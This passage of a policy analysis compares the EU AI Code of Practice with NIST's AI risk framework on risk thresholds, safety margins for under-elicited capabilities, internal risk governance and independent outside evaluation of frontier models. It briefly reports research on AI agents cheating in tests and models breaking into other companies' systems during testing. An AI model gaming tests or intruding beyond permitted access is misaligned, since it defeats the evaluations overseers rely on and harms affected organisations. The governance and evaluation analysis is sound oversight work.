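The main difference is at the start. According to NIST's *Framing Risk* (2023), a chapter of the AI RMF, the framework "does not prescribe risk tolerance". NIST thinks tolerance depends heavily on context and expects it to vary with a company's priorities and resources. Companies should follow any regulations or guidelines that already set risk criteria, and otherwise "define reasonable risk tolerance". Article 55 contains no such criteria, so the example developer must set its own. NIST also acknowledges that a risk management framework may not yet be readily applicable where nobody has worked out how to specify tolerances,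 which could make it harder for a frontier developer to rely on the AI RMF.

MAP 5.1 is fairly close to the Code's risk estimation. The company can use expected use, past uses of similar systems, public incident reports and outside feedback. These are weak evidence about a capability that no earlier model had, but the subcategory also allows "other data", which could include capability tests.

MEASURE 2.6 is the part of NIST's *AI RMF 1.0* closest to Commitment 4. To carry out this subcategory, a company has to demonstrate that, for a system it is going to deploy, the "residual negative risk does not exceed the risk tolerance". This tests the system against a limit, and a company that ignored the result could not claim to have carried out the subcategory. But how strict the test is depends on the tolerance.

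MANAGE 1.1 includes considerations that Commitment 4 doesn't mention. The company considers whether the system achieves its purposes as well as whether to go ahead. In the Playbook's advice on this subcategory, NIST's *Manage* describes it as standard practice to formally weigh a system's negative risks against its benefits. A company could conclude that a model is useful enough to customers to justify releasing it despite a greater danger of cyberattacks. A signatory to the Code would find that harder to argue. It could point to benefits that reduce the risk itself, such as help for people who defend computer networks, because the Code lists the balance between attack and defence as a source of risk. Expected revenue would not help it show that the risk was acceptable.

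MANAGE 1.4 covers residual risks only to companies that acquire an AI system and to its end users, and the Playbook suggests disclosing those risks to the relevant companies downstream. If a criminal uses a model to shut down a hospital's computers, the patients belong to neither group. The model's developer might estimate the harm to them under MAP 5.1, but it could leave that harm out of its record of residual risk and still follow NIST's wording.

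NIST's AI RMF says that where a system presents unacceptable risk, such as where severe harms are occurring or "catastrophic risks are present", development and deployment should stop safely until the company can manage the risk sufficiently. Read literally, this might stop more models than the Code does. But the passage is in the framework's introductory discussion, not among its 72 subcategories. The company also decides for itself when a risk is catastrophic and when it has become manageable.

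The Generative AI Profile narrows the gap a little with an action under GOVERN 1.3, reproduced in the Secure Controls Framework (a catalogue of cybersecurity and privacy controls), on setting minimum thresholds for performance or assurance. The thresholds should reflect measurements of the model's capabilities and risks, and the company reviews them as part of its "go/no-go" process for approving deployment. The example developer carries out this action, so it must have some thresholds, but it can choose which risks they cover and where to set them. NIST AI 800-1, the draft on misuse, is more specific about thresholds for deployment.

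### An invented example

This example and its numbers are invented. A signatory tests its models for cyber offence on a suite of 200 tasks, such as breaking into a simulated company network. Its framework has a tier that begins when a model solves 50% of the tasks, because its experts believe that a model above that level could do much of a skilled attacker's work. The company will release a model at this tier only with safeguards that block most hacking requests and vetting for any customer who needs an exception.

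Its new model completes 38% of the tasks. The company knows that its testers have missed things before. They got 24% from the previous model, and outside researchers with better tools later got 39% from it. It therefore adds a 15-point margin for under-elicitation:

38% + 15 points = 53%

The tier counts as reached, even though the new model's highest observed score is 38%, because the margin is at least 12 points. With a margin of 11 points, the model would not reach the tier, so a company in a hurry would be tempted to justify the smaller margin.

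Ordinary statistics would have given a different answer. With 200 independent tasks, the standard error of a 38% score is √(0.38 × 0.62 / 200), or about 3.4 points. A 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 31% to 45%, which is still below the tier. But that interval accounts only for chance in the choice of tasks, not for the possibility that the testers failed to draw out the model's best performance.

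If the signatory has not yet built its blocking and vetting systems, the risk is unacceptable by its own criteria and it can't put the model on general release. It must build the safeguards, test whether they withstand attempts to get around them, and repeat the assessment. The model's underlying ability might still measure 53%, but the signatory could now find the cyber risk acceptable because it has the safeguards for that tier. It would also need a margin for the chance that the safeguards fail and for any improvement in the model after testing. If the 50% tier was its highest, it must define a higher one and forecast when a model will reach it.

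The example developer has the same model, the same tests and the same score. Suppose it has also chosen 50% as its threshold. Under NIST's guidance alone, it could reasonably do any of the following:

- Compare 38% with 50%, document the statistical uncertainty, and release the model.
- Add 15 points for under-elicitation, delay the release, and build the same safeguards as the signatory.
- Add the 15 points, then raise its threshold to 60% and release the model. The Playbook suggests that companies review their risk tolerances regularly and recalibrate them as needed.

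NIST would probably prefer the second option. The AI RMF recommends measures of uncertainty in testing, and a careful company might well include under-elicitation in those measures. But the other two options are also compatible with all the subcategories, provided the company documents what it did and believes its tolerance is reasonable. The company might also have set thresholds for risks such as confabulation and privacy breaches but none for cyberattacks.

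### Don't companies set their own limits under the Code too?

In the example, the signatory set the threshold at 50%. It could have chosen 80%, which would have put the same model well below the tier even with the margin. No Measure in the Code specifies where a cyber tier should begin. If both frameworks let the company pick the number, the Code may just be a more elaborate way of letting developers approve their own models.

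Martino Lena (2026) made a related criticism in November in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs'*, arguing that providers' own criteria still partly define what counts as safe, and that the AI Office has little power over those definitions and can't easily compare them. Providers also choose what counts as a conclusive evaluation and when to stop testing, and they don't have to disclose these choices as decisions. Martino Lena proposed a public taxonomy that would make the choices visible without dictating them.

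The objection is correct about the number, and this is a serious weakness. A determined signatory could set generous tiers and then follow every later step. But it would still have less freedom than the example developer in several ways.

A signatory to the EU Code of Practice needs measurable tiers for all four compulsory risks, whereas a company that follows NIST's guidance could have a detailed tolerance for biased outputs and none for loss of control. Measurable tiers also make the result harder to fudge. An outsider with the test results can check whether a score of 53% exceeds a limit of 50%, but can't do the same for a tolerance such as "we accept only modest risks to society". Because the Code also requires a margin, a signatory can't justify accepting a risk just by showing that the raw score was below the limit.

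A signatory can move its tiers, just as the example developer can recalibrate its tolerance, but it has to record how and why it changed its framework and give the AI Office unredacted access to the new version within five business days of confirming it. Raising a threshold from 50% to 60% just after a model scored 53% would be hard to justify in that record. The example developer would keep a similar record under NIST's guidance, but would not have to show it to anyone outside the company.

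The Code's rule on stopping is also firmer than NIST's. NIST's passage begins with cases of "unacceptable" risk and leaves the company to recognise them. A signatory to the Code commits in advance to a method for recognising them, and promises not to proceed if the method finds the risk unacceptable. Prović (2025), in *From Code to Compliance*, described the Code as more prescriptive than voluntary frameworks, including the American one. The two texts support that description on this point. Prović is a policy officer at the AI Office, though the paper gives personal views.

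Most of these differences would matter much less without a regulator. A company that sets its own limits, justifies them to itself and checks its own results can convince itself that almost any risk is acceptable. Signatories must give the AI Office a detailed justification of why each model's risks are acceptable, including the safety margins. They must also keep track of the key decisions in their risk assessment and provide them on request. So Martino Lena's complaint about undisclosed choices is too strong when applied to signatories, although the Code doesn't require a separate explanation of every choice about when to stop testing.

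The AI Office can also compare companies. If most signatories start their cyber tiers at about the same level of ability and one starts much higher, the Office can ask why. The Code's definition of "appropriate" supports this comparison because it refers to best practice and the state of the art as well as to the purpose of reducing systemic risk. A signatory cannot settle the matter by citing its own tiers. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio et al., 2025) recognises at the outset that adherence to the Code is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the Act.

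How well this works depends on the people comparing the tiers. Two companies with different test suites may both set a tier at 50% and mean different things by it, and the AI Office has few people to look into such differences. The objection will be mostly right if the AI Office rarely questions a tier. Regular questioning would lead companies to expect to defend their numbers, and they would probably choose them more carefully.

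### What Article 55(1) requires

The example developer can skip any part of this procedure that the Act doesn't require. Prović's paper is a poor guide to that question, because it describes the safety framework and the comparison with risk thresholds as things that the AI Act mandates. Article 55(1) is much less specific:

| Element of the Code | Position under Article 55(1) |
|---|---|
| Four compulsory risks | Not named, but duty (b) covers possible systemic risks at EU level, which very probably include them |
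| Measurable tiers | Not required, although duty (a) requires state-of-the-art evaluation |
| Forecasts of the next tier | Not required |
| Safety margin | Not required as a separate step |
| Written justification | No general requirement, although duty (a) requires documentation of adversarial testing |
| Rule on proceeding | No explicit rule, but duty (b) requires mitigation |
| Review by a regulator | Not in Article 55(1), but other parts of the Act give the Commission power to demand information and evaluate models |

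The forecasts are the easiest element to leave out. They help providers plan, but a provider could assess and mitigate the risks of its current model without predicting its next one.

The margin is less optional than it appears, because duty (a) requires evaluation protocols that reflect the state of the art, and a test that badly underestimates what a model can do hardly meets that requirement. The example developer could add 15 points, as the signatory did, or it could fine-tune the model for hacking, give it better tools, let it run for longer, and show that the score never rose above 41%. That result would be good evidence that a large margin was unnecessary. Releasing the model based only on the first score of 38% would be much harder to defend.

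Likewise, a non-signatory has not promised to hold back a model that fails the developer's own test, but it must still mitigate the risk under duty (b), and the Commission can order it to restrict or withdraw the model. If a developer found that a model exceeded its own risk limit and released it anyway, that finding would provide much of the Commission's case against the developer.

The example developer's risk tolerance is also a weak defence. An organisation can reasonably set its own tolerance when it would suffer most of the loss, but with systemic risk most of the loss would fall on other people. Even if the developer properly documented its tolerance under MAP 1.5 and stayed within it under MEASURE 2.6, it also has to show under Article 55(1)(b) that it has assessed and mitigated the risk to those people.

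## Who inside the company answers for systemic risk

The people who decide whether a model's risk is acceptable often want to release it. If a head of product has promised the model to customers by a certain date, testers who report to that person may find it hard to recommend a delay. Under Commitment 8 of the Code, signatories therefore divide responsibility for systemic risk among several people and bodies, some of whom would normally have no part in running research or product development. A company can follow NIST's guidance on roles and accountability without dividing responsibility this way.

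Under Commitment 8, signatories define who is responsible for systemic risk (Measure 8.1), give those people appropriate resources (Measure 8.2) and promote a healthy risk culture (Measure 8.3). They describe how they allocate these responsibilities in their Safety and Security Framework, so the AI Office can see it.

### The four responsibilities

The Future of Life Institute edition of the Code lists four responsibilities under Measure 8.1:

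- Oversight is supervision of the company's processes and measures for assessing and mitigating systemic risk.
- Ownership is the management of the risks themselves, including those processes and the response to serious incidents.
- Support and monitoring is the work of helping with the processes and keeping track of how well they function.
- Assurance is advice to the board, or to another suitable independent body, on whether the processes are adequate. It comes from inside the company and, as appropriate, from outside.

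A signatory allocates these responsibilities across up to five levels: the board, the executives, the operational teams, internal assurance providers such as an audit department, and external assurance providers such as third-party auditors. The last two apply only if the company has them. The signatory can adapt the allocation to its structure and complexity.

"Board" and "executives" are simplifications. The Code refers to a "management body" with supervisory and executive functions, which may belong to different people within one body or to distinct parts of it. This doesn't quite match a typical US company, where most senior executives do not sit on the board. But the Code's examples of people in the executive function include a Head of Product and a Chief Risk Officer, so that function probably covers senior executives generally.

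Suppose a company wants to know whether its new model can break into corporate networks. The head of research is responsible for managing the risk and getting the safeguards built. A chief risk officer carries out the risk assessment and warns the chief executive if the safeguards are behind schedule. An internal auditor later checks whether everyone, including the chief risk officer, followed the company's framework and whether the framework was good enough. A board committee hears from all of them and can question the chief executive.

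This arrangement closely resembles the "three lines of defence", a risk governance model common in banking. The first line is the business itself, which takes risks and has to manage them. The second is a specialist risk function that advises and challenges the business, and the third is internal audit, which checks both and reports to the board. In *Three lines of defense against risks from AI*, Schuett (2023) noted that it is not always clear who is responsible for managing AI risk, and suggested ways for AI companies to adopt the model. Schuett argued plausibly, but without measured results, that it could reveal gaps in a company's coverage of risks and help the board oversee management.

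### The conditions for a presumption

The Code also offers signatories a safe option. If a signatory meets four conditions, as appropriate for the systemic risks of its models, the Code presumes that it has fulfilled Measure 8.1. Smaller companies get easier versions of three of them:

| Responsibility | Who holds it | Easier version for smaller companies |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | A specific board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or one or more suitable independent bodies | Primarily one board member |
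| Ownership | Executives who also run activities that may create the risk, such as research or product development; they delegate parts of it to operational managers | None |
| Support and monitoring | At least one executive who does not run such activities, such as a chief risk officer | At least one executive with this task |
| Assurance | A relevant party, such as a head of internal audit, with an internal audit function or equivalent and external assurance as appropriate | The board assesses the processes periodically |

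The condition on ownership gives responsibility for the risk to people who can act on it. A head of research can change what the company trains and when, whereas a separate safety department might only be able to complain. Holding the head of research responsible also makes it harder to treat safety as another department's problem. The arrangement may still look odd, because these people also have the strongest reasons to take the risk.

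As a check, the executive who monitors the risk "must not also be responsible" for core business activities that may produce it. The Code does not repeat this restriction for smaller companies, presumably because a start-up may have only three or four executives, all of whom work on the product.

A signatory that misses one of the four conditions loses the presumption, but it can still comply with Measure 8.1 by showing that it has defined the responsibilities clearly in some other way. A company without an audit department could try this, since internal assurance providers are among the five levels only "if available". It would still have to make somebody responsible for assurance.

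The conditions also leave large gaps. Measure 8.1 does not give the monitoring executive a veto over a release or prevent the chief executive from overruling that person. Nor does it specify how often the board committee should meet or what its members should know about AI.

### Resources and risk culture

A chief risk officer with no staff could satisfy the condition on monitoring. Measure 8.2 makes this harder by requiring the company's management bodies to oversee the allocation of appropriate resources to everyone with a responsibility under Measure 8.1. These resources include people, money, access to information and knowledge, and computing power.

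Computing power is the most unusual item on that list. Testing a frontier model thoroughly may take many of the same chips that the company's researchers want for training the next one. If the testers have to borrow time from the research team, that team can limit the testing without objecting to it. The tests will then probably miss some of what the model can do, a problem known as under-elicitation.

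Measure 8.3, on risk culture, commits signatories to taking appropriate measures to ensure that the people responsible for systemic risk approach it in a reasoned and balanced way. The Code gives seven examples of signs of a healthy risk culture. Leaders explain the framework to staff, for instance, and people can challenge decisions about risk. Incentives discourage excessive risk-taking, and staff who assess risk have enough independence to do so without bias. Employees say in anonymous surveys that they are comfortable raising concerns. They use the internal reporting channels, and the company acts appropriately on their reports.

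The remaining two signs are that the company reminds its workers of its whistleblower policy every year and does not retaliate against anyone who gives the authorities information about systemic risks from its models. To be protected, the person must have obtained the information through work for the company and have reasonable grounds to believe it. Retaliation includes dismissal, demotion, legal action, bad performance reviews and a hostile working environment. The wording seems broad enough to protect a contractor, but it is unclear whether it would protect someone who went to a newspaper.

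Measure 8.3 of the Code gives non-retaliation against whistleblowers as an example of a healthy culture, but the examples are joined by "and/or", so it is not strictly required. Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* therefore goes slightly too far when it includes whistleblower protections among the things that signatories must ensure. Still, a signatory that punished a whistleblower would struggle to argue that its culture was healthy. It might also break the law, since a separate EU directive protects whistleblowers, and one of the Code's recitals confirms that Measure 8.3 does not affect obligations under that directive.

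### The Commission's study of Commitment 8

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published by the Publications Office of the EU on 28 October 2026, examines how to interpret all three Measures. It concentrates on Measure 8.1, where it finds the greatest need for clarification, and also considers what providers should prioritise when they implement the Code.

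The study begins with a legal analysis that uses three common methods of interpretation: the ordinary meaning of the words, the surrounding text and related law, and the purpose of the provision. It also considers general principles of EU law, including proportionality and *effet utile*, the principle that a rule should have a practical effect.

These methods can lead to different conclusions. Suppose a company gives its chief risk officer a seat on the executive team but lets the head of product set that person's bonus. The ordinary meaning of the condition on monitoring allows this, because the chief risk officer does not run product development. The purpose of the condition counts against it, because the head of product would have power over the person meant to monitor the risk. Proportionality might excuse the arrangement in a company of 60 people, but probably not in one of 6,000.

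After the legal analysis, the study notes how the three Measures reflect best practices from other safety-critical industries. It then draws practical recommendations from both parts, with implementation priorities for each Measure and a detailed checklist for Measure 8.1. A signatory could use the checklist to review its own structure, while a non-signatory could base the Commitment 8 part of its gap analysis on it.

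The official record lists DG CNECT, the Commission department that includes the AI Office, as the study's only author. The study is therefore a good clue to how the regulator may read Commitment 8. But it can't change the Code, and it isn't necessarily the Commission's official position, because Commission departments also publish research by outside experts.

### Roles and culture in NIST's guidance

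Five subcategories in NIST's *AI RMF Core* (2023) cover similar ground:

| Subcategory | Outcome |
|---|---|
| GOVERN 2.1 | Roles, responsibilities and lines of communication on AI risk are documented and clear throughout the organisation |
| GOVERN 2.2 | Staff and partners receive training in AI risk management |
| GOVERN 2.3 | Executive leadership takes responsibility for decisions about the risks of developing and deploying AI systems |
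| GOVERN 4.1 | Policies and practices foster critical thinking and a "safety-first mindset" |
| GOVERN 4.2 | Teams document the risks and potential impacts of their AI technology and communicate about the impacts more broadly |

This list is reasonable, and it covers training more explicitly than Commitment 8 does. But none of the five outcomes requires a company to keep any functions separate. Under GOVERN 2.1 a company has to record who does what, but it can assign every role to one person. The executive who takes responsibility for risk decisions under GOVERN 2.3 can also be the one who most wants to launch the model.

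MEASURE 1.3 is the closest the NIST framework comes to separating assessment from development. Regular assessments of a system should involve independent assessors, internal experts who were not its front-line developers, or both, so that engineers are not the only people assessing their own work. The internal experts can still report to the same executive as the engineers, because the measure does not cover who manages them.

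The Playbook goes considerably further in NIST's *Govern*, which suggests, for GOVERN 2.1, policies that separate the management of AI development from that of testing, and policies to prevent conflicts of interest. It explains that in some companies the testers are independent of the developers and report through a risk function or directly to executives. This structure may counter groupthink and the reluctance to abandon a project after spending a lot on it, and it makes risk management harder to bypass. For GOVERN 2.3, the Playbook suggests that companies can set up board committees on AI risk.

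The advice on GOVERN 4.1 mentions the three lines of defence, though NIST thinks they may be impractical for smaller organisations. An alternative is "effective challenge", in which experts question important decisions and have enough authority to change them. myctrl.tools' *GOVERN-4.1* reproduces the suggested actions, which include involving legal, compliance and risk staff in the design process from the start and protecting insiders who report serious problems.

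A company that adopted all these suggestions would have most of the structure in Measure 8.1. But NIST says companies may borrow "as many – or as few" of the Playbook's suggestions as they like. NIST clearly understands the case for separating the roles but leaves the decision to each company.

### An organisation chart for the example developer

Suppose the example developer has 2,000 employees, too many for the Code's easier conditions, and this structure:

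- Board of directors, with an audit committee that reviews the accounts
  - Chief executive
    - Head of research
    - Head of product
      - Head of AI risk, with a team of 12
    - General counsel
    - Chief financial officer

The company has no internal audit department. The heads of research and product are each responsible for the risks in their own area and delegate parts of that work to the managers below them. The head of AI risk is not on the executive team.

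The company meets all five of NIST's outcomes. It has shared the chart with its staff, along with a page on each person's duties and whom to contact about a problem (GOVERN 2.1). All staff and the company's main partners take a yearly course on AI risk (2.2). The head of product signs each release decision and takes responsibility for it (2.3). Company policy encourages any employee to question a launch (4.1), and each team writes up the possible impacts of its work and discusses them with customers and outside researchers (4.2). The company also meets MEASURE 1.3, because the 12 people in the AI risk team did not build the model.

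If the company had signed the Code, it would meet only one of the four conditions for the presumption:

| Condition | Result | Smallest change |
|---|---|---|
| Oversight | Fails, because no board committee is responsible for systemic risk | Add systemic risk to the audit committee's duties |
| Ownership | Met by the heads of research and product | None |
| Support and monitoring | Fails, because the only executive above the AI risk team runs product development | Put the head of AI risk on the executive team, reporting to the chief executive |
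| Assurance | Fails, because nobody checks the risk processes for the board | Appoint a head of internal audit, with a small team or an outside firm, reporting to the audit committee |

These changes are fairly modest for a company of this size. The audit committee already exists, and the AI risk team can keep its 12 people and its work. The only new function is internal audit, and the phrase "or equivalent" in the Code probably lets the company hire a firm for much of it. Under Measure 8.2, the company would also have to check that the new auditor and the AI risk team had enough money, information and computing power.

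The company could instead leave the head of AI risk below executive level, reporting to the general counsel, who would take on the monitoring responsibility. This would satisfy the wording of the condition if the general counsel counts as a member of the management body. It would probably work less well, because a lawyer may be unable to tell a careful evaluation from a careless one, and the head of AI risk, who can, would still be absent when the executives decide.

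The difference would show in a case like the invented cyber test, where a 15-point margin put the model over the limit and an 11-point margin would have left it just below. Under the original chart, the head of AI risk proposes 15 points to the head of product, who is already late with the launch and asks whether 11 would be defensible. They settle on 11, and nobody else hears about the disagreement. Under the revised chart, the head of AI risk can take the disagreement to the chief executive, and the auditor can later ask why the margin changed. The chief executive might still choose 11 points, but would know that the head of AI risk had proposed 15.

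### Do separate roles make a company safer?

Banking is the most obvious comparison, because regulators there have required similar structures for years. According to the consultancy Management Solutions (2021), European rules on banks' internal governance were based on the reasoning that weak practices were closely associated with the financial crisis, though they did not trigger it. The European Banking Authority issued guidelines in 2011, and its 2017 update put more emphasis on the board's duty to oversee risk.

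This is only moderately good evidence for Commitment 8. An association does not show that better governance would have prevented the losses, since badly run banks may have had both poor risk committees and reckless traders. Large banks also generally had risk departments and internal auditors before 2008, and these did not prevent the crisis.

Part of the problem may be that a risk department can be separate and still have no influence. *Qualitative standards*, a chapter of banking rules on the UK government's legislation site, requires a bank's operational risk function to work separately from the business lines, including when it analyses risks from new products. The function must also have "adequate stature" within the bank and appropriate commitment from senior management. Measure 8.1's condition on monitoring covers the separation. A seat among the executives gives the monitor some stature,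 and Measure 8.2 adds resources, but a company could still ignore the monitor.

Banking standards are also more exact about directors' independence. The Bank for International Settlements (BIS) defines an independent director as a board member who has no management responsibilities and is under no undue influence, including from owners, that would impede objective judgment. For oversight, the Code requires a committee of the board in its supervisory function, but it does not require the committee's members to be independent in this sense, so a founder who controls an AI company's board could fill the committee with friends.

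More offices could also make each one less careful. The head of research may assume that the risk officer will catch any mistake, and the risk officer may rely on an auditor who has never trained a model. Frontier AI also lacks the long records of losses that banks can use to check their risk estimates, so an auditor may confirm only that the paperwork is complete. The Code leaves ownership of the risk with the people who run the business, which reduces this danger somewhat but can't remove it.

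Separating monitoring from product development is probably worthwhile, because it costs little and deals with an obvious conflict of interest. The case for the board committee depends more on who sits on it, and internal audit will probably become more valuable as auditors learn what good evaluations look like. A more radical option is to put monitors in the company who do not work for it. Hungary has proposed placing EU safety teams inside frontier labs, as Martino Lena noted in November.

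### The position of a non-signatory

Article 55 of the Act does not mention boards, risk officers or auditors. The example developer can therefore keep its original organization chart, as long as it carries out the article's four duties. Of the five duties on which NIST's guidance and the Code differ most, assigning responsibility for systemic risk is probably the one where the Act leaves a company the most freedom.

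The AI Office may still want to know about the chart, and a gap analysis would need an entry on Commitment 8. The developer does have clear roles, trained staff and a responsible executive, so it could list these in the entry and state that Article 55 requires no more.

That answer would be enough if the rest of the developer's evidence were strong. If tests clearly show that the model can't do much damage, it matters little who manages the testers. The reporting line becomes a problem when the evidence depends on judgment, as with the choice between a margin of 11 points and one of 15. The AI Office would have good reason to doubt a judgment in favour of release by someone who reports to the head of product. The developer could reassure it by having outsiders check the result. Moving the head of AI risk out from under the head of product could also reassure it, and would cost less.

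The developer's NIST records could count against it. It has documented its roles and reporting lines under GOVERN 2.1, and the Commission can demand documents. If the head of product overruled the AI risk team and the model then caused serious harm, those records would help the Commission argue that the developer was negligent.

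## Evaluation by independent outsiders

A developer's own testers can underestimate a model even when nobody pressures them. In the invented cyber test, the model scored 24% when the company's own staff tested it and 39% when outside researchers did. Under Appendix 3.5 of the Code, both outsiders and the signatory's own staff test a model, normally before it goes on the EU market. A company can follow all of NIST's guidance with very little outside testing, and the AI Act probably doesn't require any.

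### When signatories need outside evaluators

Unless one of the Code's two exemptions applies, signatories must have qualified outsiders test the model for each systemic risk. They could hire a security firm for cyber offence and a university laboratory for biological weapons, or one organisation that can do both.

One exemption is for a model that is at least as safe as an existing "reference model" for the risk in question. Under Appendix 2 in the Future of Life Institute edition, the reference model must either have gone on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or have completed the full risk assessment with an acceptable result, in which case the AI Office must also have received its Model Report. The signatory must know the reference model well enough to make the comparison, which the Code assumes for the signatory's own models, and must have no other reason to think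 the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

The new model then has to meet these conditions:

- The signatory doesn't foresee any materially different way for the new model to cause the harm.
- The new model scores no higher than the reference model on quick benchmarks of general capabilities and of capabilities relevant to the risk. The signatory can disregard small increases that don't materially raise the risk.
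- The signatory knows of no other difference, such as weaker safeguards, that would foreseeably make the new model materially riskier.

This exemption suits a smaller, cheaper version of an existing model. It wouldn't suit the model in the invented cyber test, which scored 38% with the company's own tools, compared with 24% for its predecessor. Outsiders got 39% from the predecessor with different tools, and a careless company might conclude from that score that the new model is no more dangerous. The company would need outside evaluators for cyber offence, even if the same model qualified for the exemption on manipulation.

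A model from before July 2025 can serve as a reference even if no outsider tested it. This gap matters less as models improve, because a large developer's main product is unlikely to be a new model that is no more capable than those older models. A reference model can also lose its status, for instance if a serious incident shows that its risks are unacceptable. The signatory then has six months to find another reference model or complete the steps it skipped, including the outside evaluation.

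The other exemption is for signatories that can't find a qualified evaluator. They must start looking early, for example with a public call that stays open for 20 business days, and promptly notify the evaluators they identify. If the search fails, they must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. In the cyber test, a company with no outside results would find it harder to justify a margin of 11 points rather than 15.

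### Who counts as independent

Under the Code, an "independent external" evaluator has "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" or on its subsidiaries and associates. The signatory also must not control the evaluator's conclusions, and contracts and conflict-of-interest policies should help ensure this. An internal audit department therefore doesn't qualify, even if it is separate from product development. An outside auditor hired for the assurance role in Measure 8.1 might be independent enough, but checking the company's processes, as that role requires, takes different skills from testing a model.

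Evaluators also need significant expertise in the risk, and skill and experience in evaluating models. They must have appropriate information security, and must agree to protect any commercial secrets they need to access.

The definition does not make clear whether an evaluator who charges the company a fee can count as independent. The Code does not mention fees, but signatories are expected to "appoint" evaluators and give them resources. If any payment counted as financial dependence, commercial testing firms would rarely qualify, and signatories would have to rely on charities, universities and governments. A more sensible test seems to be whether the evaluator could afford to lose the client. A firm with €10 million in annual revenue could probably give up a €200,000 contract after a damaging report, but it would find it very hard to risk losing a client that paid it €6 million.

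EU rules on financial audits offer a rough benchmark for independence. An auditor that earns more than 15% of its fees from a listed company it audits for three years in a row must discuss the threat to its independence with that company's audit committee. The Code sets no such threshold, but a signatory could strengthen its case that an evaluator is independent by paying a fixed fee in advance, whatever the result, and by letting the evaluator publish its findings.

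The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes a stricter arrangement for the US government's testing programme. Assessors would come from federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, whose sponsoring agreements restrict outside work. This would avoid reliance on fees from the developers they assess but make them dependent on the government, which might have its own reasons to want a model released or held back.

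### What the evaluators receive

A hostile or merely busy company could hire an excellent evaluator and then make the work impossible. Signatories therefore owe outside evaluators the same kinds of support as their own testing teams:

- **Access** to the model, including the version with the fewest safeguards. As appropriate, this extends to the model's internal activity and its chains of thought, the text in which it works through a problem before answering.
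- **Information**, such as the system prompt (the standing instructions that the model receives before a user writes anything), relevant training data and past test results.
- **Time** to design, run and analyse the tests. The Code gives at least 20 business days as an example of an appropriate period for most risks and methods.
- **Other resources**, including enough computing power to repeat tests, and engineers to fix faults that would artificially lower the scores.

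Testing the version of a model with the fewest safeguards helps evaluators distinguish refusals from inability. If they tested only the public version, they might record a refusal as an inability and miss a capability that an attacker could use after getting past the safeguards.

Signatories may not store or analyse evaluators' inputs to the model, or its replies, without the evaluators' express permission. Otherwise a signatory could train its next model to do well on the same questions.

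### Researchers' access after release

Once a model is on the market, Measure 3.5 separately requires signatories to give an "adequate number" of independent external evaluators free access to help with monitoring. This access covers the most capable version on sale, the version with the fewest safeguards, and the chains of thought if available. As with Appendix 3.5, a model that is similarly safe to a reference model is exempt.

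Signatories can give outside evaluators access to a model through an API, on company premises or on hardware the company supplies, or they can let anyone download it. They publish the criteria they use to choose among applicants. They can be more selective about who gets the version with few safeguards than about who gets the public one, which seems sensible because the version with few safeguards might help people cause harm.

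They also promise not to take legal or technical action against these researchers for testing the model or publishing their findings. To keep this protection, researchers must not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create significant risks to public safety or use their findings to threaten anyone. They must also follow the company's procedure for disclosing vulnerabilities. Under that procedure, the company can't delay publication for more than 30 business days after it learns of the findings, except in unusual cases, such as when publication would materially increase the risk.

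Evaluators under Appendix 3.5 may have only a few weeks before a launch, but researchers under Measure 3.5 have time to try ideas no one had thought of earlier, and they can study how people use the model. Their results may also help the company set its next safety margin, as the outsiders' score of 39% did.

### NIST's guidance on independent assessors

MEASURE 1.3 allows regular assessments by internal experts "and/or" independent assessors, so the example developer's AI risk team is enough to meet it. The developer could have hired an outside laboratory, but the subcategory gives it no reason to. The developer also consults domain experts, users and affected communities, but only as much as its own risk tolerance requires.

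The Generative AI Profile adds actions under this subcategory. One is to engage in internal and external evaluations, red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), impact assessments or other structured exercises with human feedback. Another is to verify that the people who conduct these exercises aren't directly involved in developing the same model.

The example developer carries out every relevant action, so on a natural reading it gets some outside evaluation. But the action lists the exercises with an "or", so one may be enough, and it does not specify which risks evaluators should test, what access they should have or how long they should get. The developer could invite a dozen customers to spend two days trying to provoke offensive answers. This would be worth doing, but it would reveal almost nothing about whether the model could attack a power grid.

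### Testing by CAISI

The obvious place for a US developer to get a serious outside evaluation is CAISI, which tests models under voluntary memoranda of understanding. In March 2026 NIST listed three such memoranda with frontier laboratories, and apparently others with Britain's AI Security Institute and the US General Services Administration. OpenAI and Anthropic signed the first agreements of this kind with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024.

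The agreements give CAISI "privileged access" to models before and after release. The companies waive their terms of service so CAISI can attack the safeguards and look for security flaws. It shares the results with them confidentially so they can make improvements. Besides its cyber, chemical and biological tests, CAISI measures general ability in software engineering, reasoning and mathematics, and checks whether attackers can hijack AI agents. For the national security work, it chairs a task force that includes the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Department of Energy.

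Before it stopped publishing, CAISI released reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek's models and research on how AI agents cheat in tests. NIST also unveiled a separate platform in July 2026. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) reports that the platform will use exclusive data to grade models' performance in select areas. Good performance is not evidence of low systemic risk and is sometimes evidence of high risk.

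CAISI's independence has also become less certain. ABC News reported that CAISI officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office, and that critics feared the administration might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought the arrangement might bring the centre more attention and money. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), citing The Information, described a plan to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House, where they would work under the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

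### The White House framework and the companies' pledge

In June 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which led to a second route for government testing. Under the order, agencies design a classified benchmark to identify "covered frontier models" by their cyber capabilities. Participating developers then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to selected "trusted partners", such as companies that run critical infrastructure.

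Officials finished the framework by the start of August, days after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other companies' systems during tests. *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says* (Rozen, 2026) reports that the tests measure hacking capabilities, but that a White House official did not immediately explain the metrics or how the government would report results. The White House also refused to disclose who had seen the framework or when companies would use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). CBS News found that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September.

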